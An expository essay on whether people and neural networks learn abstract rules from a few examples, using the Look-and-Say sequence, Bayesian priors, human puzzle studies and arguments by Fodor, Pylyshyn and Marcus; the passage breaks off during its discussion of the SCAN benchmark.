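# Few-Shot Rule Learning: Do Neural Networks Acquire Abstract Rules from a Handful of Examples?

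## What it means to learn a rule from a few examples

Few-shot rule learning means working out a rule from a handful of examples and applying it to new cases. People do this when they solve number puzzles or figure out a card game's house rules that nobody has explained to them. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks do the same or reach the same answers by other means, partly because they use the words "learn" and "rule" loosely. A number puzzle called the Look-and-Say sequence helps make both words more precise, since its rule is short and anyone can check an answer by hand.

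In the sequence that begins 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221, each term describes the one before it. The first term is one 1, so the second is 11. That is two 1s, so the third is 21. That is one 2 and one 1, so the fourth is 1211. Read from left to right, 1211 is one 1, one 2 and two 1s, so the fifth is 111221. That is three 1s, two 2s and one 1, so the sixth is 312211. Each count covers a *run*, an unbroken stretch of the same digit. Ekhad and Zeilberger's *Proof of Conway's Lost Cosmological Theorem* gives the general rule that a string made of m₁ copies of a₁, then m₂ copies of a₂, and so on, becomes m₁a₁m₂a₂ and so on.

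Dresden and Siehler (2024) trace the puzzle to a meeting of the Dutch and British teams at the 1977 International Mathematical Olympiad, though they say it may be older, in *Look, There's More to Say about Conway's Look and Say Sequence*. According to Foo, in *The Number Sequence That Needs to Be Said*, a Cambridge student with a friend at the competition passed it to the mathematician John Conway, who could not solve it. Conway later built a mock-chemical theory of such sequences in *The Weird and Wonderful Chemistry of Audioactive Decay* (1987), which had first appeared in a student journal. His results include that the sequence never contains a digit above 3 or a run longer than three, and that in the long run each term is about 30% longer than the last.

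### Rival rules for the same examples

Suppose a solver has seen only 1, 11, 21. The Look-and-Say rule gives 1211 next. The most obvious rule is to add ten each time, which also fits all three terms but gives 31.

The fourth term, 1211, does. Yet two other rules still fit. One ignores runs and counts each digit's total in the whole term, listing the digits in the order they first appear. It agrees with Look-and-Say up to 1211, which holds three 1s and one 2, and so it gives 3112. The other is a cubic polynomial through the four points:

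a(n) = 1 + 10(n − 1) + (590/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

The cubic through the first four Look-and-Say terms, 1, 11, 21 and 1211, gives 4761 as the fifth. Adding c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) to the cubic leaves the first four terms unchanged and adds 24c to the fifth, so a suitable c can make the fifth term any number. Zadrozny (2022), in *Abstraction, Reasoning and Deep Learning*, makes the general point that infinitely many smooth functions agree with Look-and-Say at every term.

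The fifth term, 111221, eliminates 3112 and 4761, but other rules still fit. A polynomial of one degree higher passes through all five points and gives 544151 next. A more interesting rival is Look-and-Say with the counts written in base three, a variant that Dresden and Siehler study in its own right. Three is written "10" in base three, and no run of three appears before the fifth term, so a solver using this rule matches Look-and-Say for five terms and then writes 1012211.

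| Rule | 4th term | 5th term | 6th term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add ten | 31 | | |
| Count each digit's total | 1211 | 3112 | |
| Cubic through four points | 1211 | 4761 | |
| Quartic through five points | 1211 | 111221 | 544151 |
| Look-and-Say, counting in base three | 1211 | 111221 | 1012211 |
| Look-and-Say | 1211 | 111221 | 312211 |

Seeing more terms of a sequence cannot always distinguish two rules. Dresden and Siehler point out that in the look-and-say sequence, Conway treated a count of ten as a single item, so a string of ten 5s becomes "10, 5" and then "one 10, one 5". A solver who works digit by digit would instead see 105 and read out one 1, one 0, one 5. Starting from 1, no run ever gets near ten, so the two rules produce the same sequence forever even though they are different.

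People also sometimes infer a different rule from the one intended. In one grid puzzle from *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), participants had to complete a rotating pattern. Fifty-four people gave the right answer, but more gave one of three recurring wrong answers. Most of those who went wrong had settled on another rule rather than guessing at random.

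### Weighing the rivals

If examples never single out one rule, a learner needs some way of ranking the rules that remain. The standard account is Bayes' rule. Call each candidate rule a hypothesis h, and the examples X. Then

P(h | X) = P(X | h) · P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) · P(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses under consideration. P(h) is the *prior*, how plausible the learner takes h to be before seeing any examples. P(X | h) is the *likelihood*, how probable the examples would be if h were the rule. The result, the posterior, is how plausible h is afterwards.

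A rule like Look-and-Say fixes every term exactly, so the likelihood of the examples under it is 1 if it produces them and 0 if it doesn't. Examples can therefore only eliminate rules, and the prior alone ranks those that remain. For example, suppose a solver considers just four rules, with invented prior odds of 3000 for "add ten", 200 for Look-and-Say, 100 for "count each digit's total" and 1 for the cubic. After 1, 11, 21, all four survive, and "add ten" has a probability of 91% against 6% for Look-and-Say. The next term, 1211, eliminates "add ten", and Look-and-Say rises to 66% only because that competitor is gone. Its odds against "count each digit's total" remain two to one until 111221 eliminates the latter.

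A learner of this kind can also predict the next term without choosing a single rule, by weighting each surviving hypothesis's prediction by its posterior probability. After 1211, the solver above would assign 66% probability to 111221, 33% to 3112 and the remainder to 4761.

One old way to choose the prior is to prefer the rule with the shortest description. This can be made exact by writing each rule as a computer program of length L bits and setting the prior proportional to 2^−L, so that each extra bit halves the rule's plausibility. This prior penalizes the polynomials. The cubic needs four coefficients to fit four terms and the quartic needs five to fit five, so each only restates the data, and the description grows with every term it has to explain. The Look-and-Say program stays the same length however long the sequence gets. It is short by most standards; *Conway's cosmological theorem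 and automata theory* (2024) models the process as a finite-state machine, one of the simplest kinds of computer.

But the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. In English, the Look-and-Say rule is four words, "read it out loud". In a language that has only arithmetic, it is a long formula, while "add ten" stays short. Calling a rule simple therefore assumes something about which notions the learner already has, and designers of puzzle tests make that assumption openly. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of such tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, finds the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists among ARC-AGI's assumptions a simplicity principle, defined over notions people are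 thought to share, such as objects, number and basic geometry. The designers of *ARCANA* (2026), a set of similar puzzles, keep the rule most natural to people when two rules fit. If they find a second plausible answer, they conclude that the puzzle has too few examples and revise it.

The number game, a small laboratory task, shows how much the prior matters. The experimenter shows a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, and the player judges which other numbers belong. Because the examples are drawn from the concept's set, the likelihood can favor some of the hypotheses that fit over others, as well as rule out those that don't. If the examples are 2 and 8, both "even numbers" and "powers of two" fit, but there are fifty even numbers up to 100 and only six powers of two from 2 to 64. Two random draws would produce that pair with probability 1 in 2,500 under the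 first concept and 1 in 36 under the second. The likelihood therefore favors the smaller set, a preference called the size principle.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, fitted versions of the Bayesian model to people's judgments on 255 such sets of one to four numbers, scoring each version by its distance from the human answers (0 is a perfect match, 1 the worst possible). The full model scored 0.36. Replacing the size principle with a plain yes-or-no likelihood did no harm (0.33), while removing the prior was the worst change they tried (0.66). For OpenAI's model o1-mini the order was reversed, and the version without a prior fitted best. A learner with no prior favours the smallest set that fits the examples. If the only example is 15, that is the set of 15 alone, so the learner does not generalise at all, and o1-mini, shown a single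 number, mostly stuck to that number. o1-mini is a 2024 model and the finding may well not hold for its successors, but any generalisation a learner makes from one example comes from its prior.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the prompt

*Few-shot learning* means learning a new task from a handful of examples, usually one to ten. *Rule induction* is narrower and means inferring from examples a general procedure that also determines the answer for new cases. In practice, tests of rule induction nearly always require the solver to apply the rule correctly as well as find it. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), which tests whether models can infer grammatical features of languages, proposes pairing such a test with one that supplies the rule and asks only for its application. Comparing the two would show whether a model failed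 to find the rule or failed to apply it.

In *transduction*, the learner goes from the examples and the new case straight to an answer without stating a rule. A solver who writes "read out the runs" and then works out 312211 has done rule induction, while one who looks at the five terms and produces 312211 has done transduction. Their answers are identical, and transduction leaves open whether the solver used something like the rule without stating it.

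A *neural network* is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as turning negative results into zero, and passes the results to the next layer. *Training* sets the weights. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this process, often for millions of examples or more. A *language model* is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text.

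Such a model can learn a task in two ways. A developer can train it further on examples of the task, which changes its weights. Or a user can put the examples in the prompt, the text the model receives, and ask for the next case. The model then adapts its answers without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*, and it is the closest equivalent in a language model to a person looking at 1, 11, 21, 1211 on a sheet of paper.

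The Look-and-Say sequence is a poor test of rule learning. The puzzle has appeared in books and magazines such as Scientific American for decades, so a language model that continues it correctly may have seen it in training. This kind of recall is hard to prevent. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* reports that models rely on what they already know about a language whenever they recognise it. Researchers now encipher the text, but a cipher that stays within the language's own alphabet leaves accents and other marks that can reveal which language it is.

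### Four grades of evidence

How could an observer tell that a learner has the rule? The evidence comes in four grades:

1. The learner gets the next item right.
2. It also gets unfamiliar and longer inputs right.
3. It can state the rule.
4. Something inside the learner carries the rule and produces its answers.

Most benchmarks test only up to grade 1, or close to it. According to *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026), ARC-AGI-style tests count a puzzle as solved when every cell of the answer grid is correct, and they supply the answers but not the rules behind them. That makes it hard to know whether a model learned the intended rule, because it could also get the right answer by recall or from a different rule. In one puzzle that Beger and colleagues used, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude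 Sonnet 4, which received the colours as code numbers, gave the right colour but stated a different rule: take the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. The code numbers were arbitrary, and with a different numbering the same rule could have given the wrong answer.

Unfamiliar inputs reveal such cases, but even a long record of right answers may not, as Look-and-Say shows. Since the sequence contains only the digits 1 to 3 in runs of at most three, a table with nine entries ("111 becomes 31", "22 becomes 22" and so on) would continue it for ever without an error. A learner who had memorised the table would score perfectly without any notion of counting. Zadrozny suggests testing with 446988, which should become 24161928, because the table has no entries for 4, 6, 8 or 9. Long inputs are a separate test, because a learner can handle short strings with partial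 tricks that fail on longer ones. Zadrozny's own networks made very few errors on test data but still failed on terms of the sequence itself.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) applied grade 2 to language models with 1,600 new grid puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%, and it solved 63% of the test grids overall. If it had either found a rule and applied it perfectly or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the puzzles. If it had instead had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1%. The actual 23% lies between these figures, as one would expect if the model often found only part of a rule, or found the rule but applied it unreliably.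 The scores cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Ambiguous puzzles are unlikely to explain the failures, since the researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand, and on 69% of the puzzles all ten grids were solved by at least one model.

In the same study, a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles got 18% of the test grids right with three examples per puzzle and 77% with 24. Three examples were too few for that network to rule out enough of the competing rules.

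Grade 2 has a limit that no test removes, because any finite set of inputs leaves some pair of rules that it can't tell apart, as with the two ways of reading ten 5s. Conversely, failure on a long input doesn't show that the rule is missing. Even a person who knows the rule perfectly would make a mistake copying out the term after 59 steps, which Zadrozny puts at 12,680,852 digits.

Asking a learner to state the rule can be a poor test of what it has learned. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested four language models from 2024 and early 2025 on rules that sorted objects by attributes, each of which could be low, medium or high. A rule might require two particular attributes to be high, or either one of them. The researchers gave the models between 100 and 200 labelled objects, many more than in few-shot learning, and checked that only one rule fitted the labels. The models labelled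 new objects correctly 67% to 83% of the time. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to the same objects, accuracy fell to between 50% and 63%, where chance is 50%. The stated rules typically named nearly every attribute, relevant or not.

So a learner can do well and describe its rule badly. It may have learned no rule and simply judged new cases by their similarity to earlier ones. Or it may have learned the rule but lost part of it in the wording. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) argues that forcing a model to put its insight into a sentence discards small but essential details. Liu and colleagues also found that a much smaller model, after training on both stating rules and predicting, recovered the exact rule 97% of the time, which suggests that stating a rule is partly a separate skill. People are better at it, or at least their descriptions match their performance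 more closely. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), the rank correlation between stating the rule well and playing efficiently was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models.

A learner can state the right rule and still give the wrong answer. When Beger and colleagues gave models the puzzles as images, OpenAI's o3 stated the intended rule on 40% of them but produced the right grid on 29%. A learner might also state one rule and follow another, though in that study the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

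Grade 4 concerns the process that produces the answers. For Look-and-Say, an observer at least has something clear to look for. A machine that applies the rule from left to right has to track the current digit and how many times it has appeared in a row. When the digit changes, the machine writes down the count and the old digit, then restarts the count at one. With three digits and runs of up to three, this takes nine states plus a starting state. If a network works this way, some of its internal values should vary with the count, but it might apply the rule quite differently.

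Networks do contain structure that partly matches abstract rules. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal activations of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read a puzzle's examples. Activations for puzzles with similar operations, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to be close together, even when the grids looked different. The researchers call this a correlation, since a pattern can exist in a network without affecting its answers. To test whether this one does, they propose shifting the activations towards the "recolour" cluster and seeing whether the model starts recolouring. Even if it did, that would only show that the model uses a representation of the type of operation. A puzzle's rule also includes which objects to recolour, and the activations grouped much less strongly by that property.

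## How people find the rule

Psychologists have timed people on puzzles of this kind, recorded their mistakes and asked them to write down the rules they found, but none of that work seems to cover Look-and-Say. No published study appears to report how many people solve it or how many terms they need, so the evidence is anecdotal.

In Zadrozny's experience, most people get the pattern after seeing half a dozen terms, and saying the sequence aloud seems to help. Conway, the best-known exception, recalled that he needed some explanation to understand it. In The Incidental Economist's *The “Look and Say” Sequence*, a blogger describes finding the puzzle in Clifford Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg*, failing to solve it, and getting the answer from Stoll by e-mail around 1991. These stories are weak evidence about the average person, since people who solve a puzzle in a minute rarely write about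 it.

### What a solver has to do

The main obstacle is probably the assumption that the terms are quantities. Anyone who has met number sequences at school will first look for arithmetic, and "add ten" fits the first three terms. Then the differences jump to 1,190 and 110,010. A solver can now try more complicated arithmetic, or can read 1211 as four separate digits instead of one thousand two hundred and eleven. SciLogs' *A puzzle for November* suggests that people who struggle may be looking for a link between the values of the numbers, and that the puzzle is arguably more linguistic than mathematical. Frasier, in *Math Puzzle*, similarly says that it calls for "quite nonmathematical" thinking.

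Once the solver sees the terms as marks, they only have to group equal neighbours, count each group, and write the count in front of its digit. Each step is easy, and Zadrozny thinks the difficulty lies in combining them. A solver who counts the digits without grouping them will be right up to 1211 and wrong at the next term. They are close to the answer but may well take the mismatch as a reason to abandon counting.

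Reading the terms aloud helps because a solver who reads 11 as "one one" instead of "eleven" is more likely to notice that it consists of two ones, which gives the next term, 21. In the terms of the previous section, the rule is short in ordinary speech and long in arithmetic, so a solver's chances depend on which of the two languages they search first. Another clue is that every term after the first has an even number of digits (2, 2, 4, 6, 6, 8), because each run of identical digits contributes a pair.

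### Letter series

Psychologists have a much more detailed account of how people solve a related puzzle, the letter series found on many intelligence tests. In these, the test-taker has to continue a sequence such as abmcdmefm. *Human Acquisition of Concepts for Sequential Patterns* (Simon and Kotovsky, 1963) described a computer program that solved such series, and the two developed the theory further in 1973. *Process training derived from a computer simulation theory* (Holzman, Glaser and Pellegrino, 1976) describes the four things the program does.

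The solver looks for relations between letters. Three relations are enough for all 15 series in the standard set: the same letter, the next letter of the alphabet, and the letter before. The solver also looks for the period, the interval at which a relation recurs or breaks off. In abmcdmefm, the letter m returns at every third place, so the period is three. The solver then combines the relations and the period into a description, such as "groups of three, each ending in m, with the other letters running through the alphabet", holds it in memory, and uses it to write g, h, m.

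If people build such descriptions, series that need longer ones should be harder. Kotovsky and Simon wrote each description in a compact notation and counted the characters. Among high-school students, the rank correlation between that count and difficulty was 0.80, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Holzman and colleagues gave the same series to primary-school children and found correlations of 0.79 and 0.77 in two groups. The children got 72% of the blanks wrong when the answer was the next letter and 33% when it was the same letter.

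The researchers then tried teaching parts of the process. They selected 36 children who had made mistakes on at least eight of the 15 series and taught half of them to spot relations and find periods, in about four half-hour sessions. None of the exercises was a complete series to continue, so the children had to combine the two skills themselves. Errors fell by 32% in the trained group and 13% in the untrained group. This is modest support for the theory, since only 34 children finished and the difference barely passed a one-sided significance test. A second experiment makes the result harder to interpret, because fifth-graders who took the test four times without training improved about as much as the trained children had. Third-graders did not improve. The older children may already have had the necessary skills and needed only practice in using them.

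A solver that had only these three relations and searched for a fixed period could not solve Look-and-Say, because the sequence's runs vary in length and its rule relates each whole term to the next. Kotovsky and Simon's theory explains how people search a small set of ideas that includes the right ones. To solve Look-and-Say, people also have to notice that the usual ideas don't work.

### What people bring to a new rule

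Some of the ideas Look-and-Say requires appear very early in life. Seeing a run means noticing that neighbouring items are the same, whatever they are. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) played infants about two minutes of three-syllable sentences that all followed either the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", or ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, some in the familiar pattern and some in the other, and nearly all of them attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern. They could not have done this by remembering which syllable followed which. They might have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, but infants also told ABB from AAB, and both of those contain one. Researchers still disagree about whether this ability amounts to having a rule, but it is at least a sensitivity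 to sameness that carries over to new material.

Adults can pick up more elaborate rules from a small set of examples. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human Few-Shot Learning of Compositional Instructions*, invented a tiny language in which every instruction stood for a row of coloured circles. Some words meant a colour, and others meant an operation, such as repeating a circle three times or swapping the order of two phrases. After studying 14 instructions and their outputs, adults gave the right row for new combinations roughly four times in five. Many of their errors came from a tendency to give each word exactly one circle or to put the circles in the same order as the words. These habits would work well in many real languages, but the invented language was designed to violate them.

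The number game from the previous section measures how such expectations combine with evidence. Tenenbaum, who devised it, found that after a single example, 16, people's guesses spread over several kinds of number, including other even numbers, other powers of two, and numbers close to 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they settled firmly on powers of two. The size principle accounts for the change. There are fifty even numbers to draw from and only six powers of two, so each example multiplies the odds in favour of powers of two by 50/6, or about 8.3, and four examples multiply them by about 4,800. Someone who at first thought "even numbers" a hundred times more plausible would still prefer it after one example, but after four would prefer powers of two by about 48 to 1.

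People's judgments sharpen in this way, but people may not be doing this calculation, since Bazigaran and Sohn's model fitted human answers at least as well without the size principle as with it.

### Settling too early

Unlike in the number game, where the experimenter picks the examples, participants pick most of them in a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter says that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule. The participant proposes other triples, hears whether each one fits, and names the rule when confident of it. Next Big Idea Club's *80% of People Couldn’t Solve This Simple Puzzle* describes someone who tried 3, 6, 9 and 4, 8, 12, heard "yes" both times, tried more of the same kind, and announced that the numbers were multiples of the first. The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only about one person in five named it on the first attempt.

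Every triple this participant proposed fitted both rules, so the answers could not eliminate either. A single triple such as 3, 7, 8 would have eliminated one, because it is increasing but 7 and 8 are not multiples of 3. In Bayesian terms, each "yes" was equally likely under both rules, so it did not change the odds between them.

Their first guess was more reasonable than the result suggests. There are 161,700 increasing triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, and only 33 of them consist of a number, its double and its triple. If the experimenter had drawn a triple at random from all the increasing ones, the chance of getting one of those 33 would have been 1 in 4,900, so a learner who follows the size principle would rightly favor the narrower rule after seeing 2, 4, 6. The experimenter in fact chose the triple deliberately, but the participants had no way of knowing that. They can fairly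 be blamed for not testing their guess.

People solving the Look-and-Say sequence cannot propose their own terms, so they can only test a rule against the terms they are given. Someone who settles on "add ten" after seeing 1, 11, 21 will see the rule fail at the next term, 1211, even if they weren't looking for a counterexample. A wrong rule is easier to miss in most grid puzzles, because solvers see all the examples at once and must choose to check the rule against each one.

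### Grid puzzles

ARC puzzles come closest to Look-and-Say in that the solver does not know in advance what kind of rule to expect. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) was the first behavioural study of them. Its 95 participants, recruited online, each got ten puzzles from a set of 40. The 40 were chosen at random from the puzzles in ARC's public training set that had small output grids and a single test case. Each puzzle came with two to six examples. Participants built the answer grid from a blank one. They had three attempts and were told only whether each was correct.

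People solved 84% of the puzzles on average, according to the paper's results (its abstract gives 80%). The most common score was ten out of ten. On 65% of the puzzles, at least four-fifths of the people succeeded, but only 38% solved the hardest. Puzzles that involved logic, rotations or flips tended to be hardest, and simple recolouring tended to be easy.

People waited an average of 36 seconds before touching the grid and took about three minutes per puzzle. Johnson and colleagues traced every step people took on a puzzle that required lining up three coloured boxes. They found that people took many different routes but passed through the same few intermediate grids, typically ones in which a whole box had just reached its place. People were moving objects rather than colouring cells. Their written descriptions also suggest this, since a couple of them called a square sticking out beside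 a box its "tail".

*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) gave every participant the same 75 puzzles, called CogARC, in sessions of about two hours. Forty people recruited through a university job board worked under supervision on a video call, and 220 more took part online. The researchers compared their results with those of H-ARC, an earlier and larger study of people on ARC.

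| Study | Participants | Puzzles | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 95, online | 40, ten per person | 84% |
| CogARC, supervised | 40 | 75 per person | 90% |
| CogARC, online | 220 | up to 75 per person | 80% |
| H-ARC | online | ARC training set | 76% |

A puzzle's difficulty depended mostly on its rule. In the online group, difficulty correlated at 0.61 with how complex three raters had judged the rule to be, and hardly at all with grid size, the number of colours, or the number of cells that needed changing. People also looked longer at the examples of harder puzzles before they began to draw (a correlation of 0.69), but how efficiently they drew had no relation to difficulty. Johnson and colleagues had similarly found that fewer people solved the puzzles that needed longer descriptions to explain (a correlation of −0.50).

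In letter series and in two sets of grid puzzles, rules that take longer to describe are harder for people. A prior that favours short rules predicts this, but longer rules could also be harder because they take more care to apply. Success rates don't distinguish people who never found the rule from those who found it but made a mistake applying it. The long looking times before the first move suggest that finding the rule is a large part of the difficulty.

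In one CogARC puzzle, the rule was to turn every connected group of fewer than three same-coloured squares green. Two wrong grids came up repeatedly, and most people who produced them drew them as directly as others drew the right one. A few cleared their work partway through, started over, and arrived at the same wrong grid. These people were applying a rule they believed in, much as Wason's participants did. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points from the first attempt to the second and by another 4 on the third, but a fifth of the puzzles still went unsolved.

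### What limits people

Results varied widely around the averages. In the online CogARC group, one person solved 14% of the puzzles they attempted and others solved all of them. First-attempt success on individual puzzles varied as much, from 12% to 98%. Claims about what people can do therefore depend heavily on which people and which puzzles they refer to.

Over the course of the CogARC sessions, people started drawing sooner and became slightly less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that fatigue may explain part of this, but the fifth-graders improved just by repeating letter-series tests. The difference is probably in the puzzles. Holzman and colleagues built their later test by shifting each series in the earlier one along the alphabet, so the same fifteen underlying patterns recurred. CogARC's designers chose puzzles whose rules overlapped as little as possible. Practice helps people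 with rules they have met before but seems to do little for their ability to find new ones, at least over two hours.

Children do get better at finding rules over the years, though. When Holzman and colleagues screened children for their experiment, none of the six first-graders got eight or more of the 15 letter series right, while eight of the 14 sixth-graders did. The two groups differ in age, schooling and general knowledge of the alphabet, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

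In *What Underlies Rapid Learning and Systematic Generalization in Humans*, Nam and McClelland (2021) taught adults a technique for solving Sudoku puzzles through a short tutorial, with explanations when they went wrong, and then tested whether they could use it on puzzles unlike the training ones. Many did not learn it, but those who did generalised well. Participants with more education, particularly in basic mathematics, were more likely to succeed, as were those who could describe the strategy in words. Nam and McClelland propose that people learn new rules quickly partly because years of being taught with explanations have prepared them to.

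That is a correlation from a task where people receive instruction, and people who study mathematics for longer may differ in other ways from the start. Still, it weakens the common picture of an adult working out a rule from five examples with no relevant experience. Adults have had decades of practice with counting, copying, symmetry and puzzles. Schooling can also make a rule harder to find. Arithmetic lessons teach people to treat a row of digits as a quantity, and a Look-and-Say solver has to put that habit aside first.

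Memory limits people later, once they have the rule. To extend a letter series, they must keep the whole description in mind while working out each letter. Holzman and colleagues suspected that success at this step depends largely on working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold and use at once. In their data, children missed 40% of the blanks at the start of a period and about 57% of those in the middle or at the end. Look-and-Say requires more memory as its terms get longer. Turning 21 into 1211 in one's head is easy, but turning the eleventh term, which has 26 digits, into the twelfth takes pencil and paper, and most people would still make an occasional mistake.

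### What counts as the human baseline

Whether a machine matches people on these tasks depends on which human figure is used, and the figures in the studies above differ widely. According to the CogARC paper, H-ARC participants solved 60% of puzzles on the first attempt, 73% by the second and 76% by the third. Comparing a model's single attempt with the 76% would understate its ability relative to people, and comparing its three attempts with the 60% would overstate it. Feedback between attempts also matters, because a person who is told an answer is incorrect learns that at least one candidate rule is wrong.

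People and programs should be compared on the same puzzles, so a human score from the public training set should not be compared with a machine score from a hidden set. Johnson and colleagues ran the winning program from an early ARC contest on their 40 puzzles, and it solved 57.5% of them, although it had solved only 21% of the contest's hidden test set. The gap may exist partly because the program's builder could study the public puzzles while writing it, and partly because the hidden puzzles are harder.

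Average scores also depend on who is tested. The online CogARC participants were all between 18 and 35, and about 61% had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers excluded 13 of the original 233, who solved ten puzzles or fewer. This is sensible, since some paid online participants will click through without trying, but it raises the average. The supervised group did better, at about 90%, but the researchers collected no demographic details that would show how it differed from the online group.

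A score for "people" can describe the average person or a group. In Johnson and colleagues' study of 40 puzzles, the average person solved 84%, but at least one of the roughly 23 people who tried each puzzle solved it, with up to three attempts per person. The right machine comparison for the group result is a large number of separate runs, and for the 84% it is the average run.

No human baseline exists for Look-and-Say, and collecting one now would be difficult because many people have already seen the answer. A better test would use an unfamiliar rule of similar length, give people and models the same number of terms and attempts, and ask both to state the rule and continue the sequence. It should also let people write things down so that they can look back at their intermediate steps, as a model can when it works through a problem in text.

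## The view that networks fit patterns and not rules

On one view, neural networks never acquire rules. Training adjusts the weights to fit regularities in the examples, and the network then responds to a new input based on its similarity to those examples. Such a network could be right on nearly every input that resembles its training data and fail on inputs that don't, while a learner that had acquired the rule would apply it to both.

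This view is older than language models, and most of its evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch on a single task. It is less clear how much that evidence implies about larger networks that have been trained more broadly.

### Thoughts made of parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", a property they call systematicity. They contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book, since "you can learn any part of a phrase book without learning the rest". Unlike a native speaker, a phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

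Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by supposing that speakers build sentences from parts, using rules that accept any part of the right kind. A speaker who can put "John" before "loves" and "the girl" after it can therefore also swap them. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must also consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.

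Nothing about a neural network guarantees this. A network could have one unit for "John, doing the loving" and another for "John, being loved", with no more connection between them than between any other two units. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could be systematic, because engineers can build an ordinary symbol-processing computer out of network units. But they argue that a systematic network would be just hardware running a symbol system. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma for anyone who thinks networks explain the mind, because the network either fails to account for systematic thought or accounts for it by implementing the theory it was supposed to replace.

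The dilemma is hard to test because any network that succeeds counts as an implementation of a symbol system. A claim about what networks learn from a given set of examples is easier to test.

### Rules over variables

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who led the infant study in the previous section, made such a claim in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). Its starting example pairs 2 with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8. Asked what goes with 7, people say 7, but the rule "keep even numbers as they are and subtract one from odd numbers" fits the pairs equally well and gives 6.

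The rule people choose is y = x, where x is a *variable*, a placeholder for any number, including one the learner has never seen. Look-and-Say also uses variables, since it works for any digit and any count.

Marcus trained a small network to copy numbers written as ten binary digits, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. After training on all 1,024 strings, it copied perfectly. He then trained it on only the even numbers, which in binary always end in 0. Given an odd number, the network copied the first nine digits and wrote 0 for the last, which subtracts one from the number. For example, 1111111111 became 1111111110. The network had therefore generalised according to the rule that people ignore. The result stayed the same when Marcus varied the number of hidden units and layers, the learning rate and the order of the examples.

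The reason lies in the formula that adjusts the weights. For the connection from unit a to output unit j, the change after each example is

Δw = η · (tⱼ − oⱼ) · oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) · xₐ

where η sets the speed of learning, tⱼ is the correct output, oⱼ is the actual output, and xₐ is the activity of unit a. In every even number the last input digit is 0, so for that unit xₐ is always zero and its weights never move from their random starting values. The formula for output j also contains nothing about the other outputs. Nine output units can learn to copy without the tenth learning anything from them, and the tenth, whose correct answer was 0 in every example, learned to give 0.

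Marcus calls the network's answer a reasonable induction, since no example had ended in 1, but his point is that people make a different one. Training on a related task did not fix this. He trained the network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It still failed to reverse the odd ones.

Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, describes several limits of this argument. A network can have a single input unit, whose activity level represents the entire number, and a single output unit. If the weight between them is 1, the network copies any number, and it can learn that weight from very few examples. Even the network with one unit per digit could copy odd numbers with the right weights, but training on even numbers does not produce those weights. Marcus therefore rejects the claim that networks cannot represent rules.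 People do not always generalise freely either. In one experiment he cites, people learned to correct for a distorted computer pointer, but their corrections weakened farther from where they had practised.

It is debatable how far Marcus's argument applies to modern language models. These models use the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn about copying a word in one position also applies at the others. Marcus's network did not share weights in this way. His argument still applies to symbols that were absent from training. A network trained only on 1, 2 and 3 has no trained weights for a 4, so nothing in its training would lead it to turn 446988 into 24161928. However, a model trained on a large part of the internet will seldom encounter a new symbol.

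### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, studied this question in the kind of network that was then standard for machine translation. One *recurrent network* reads the input one word at a time, keeping a running memory of what it has read, and a second one writes the output step by step. Their task, SCAN, is to translate commands into actions. For example, "turn left twice" becomes two left turns, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. SCAN has 20,910 commands, all built from thirteen words.

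The best network trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, still got roughly 93% of the others right, but with 1% it got only 5% right.

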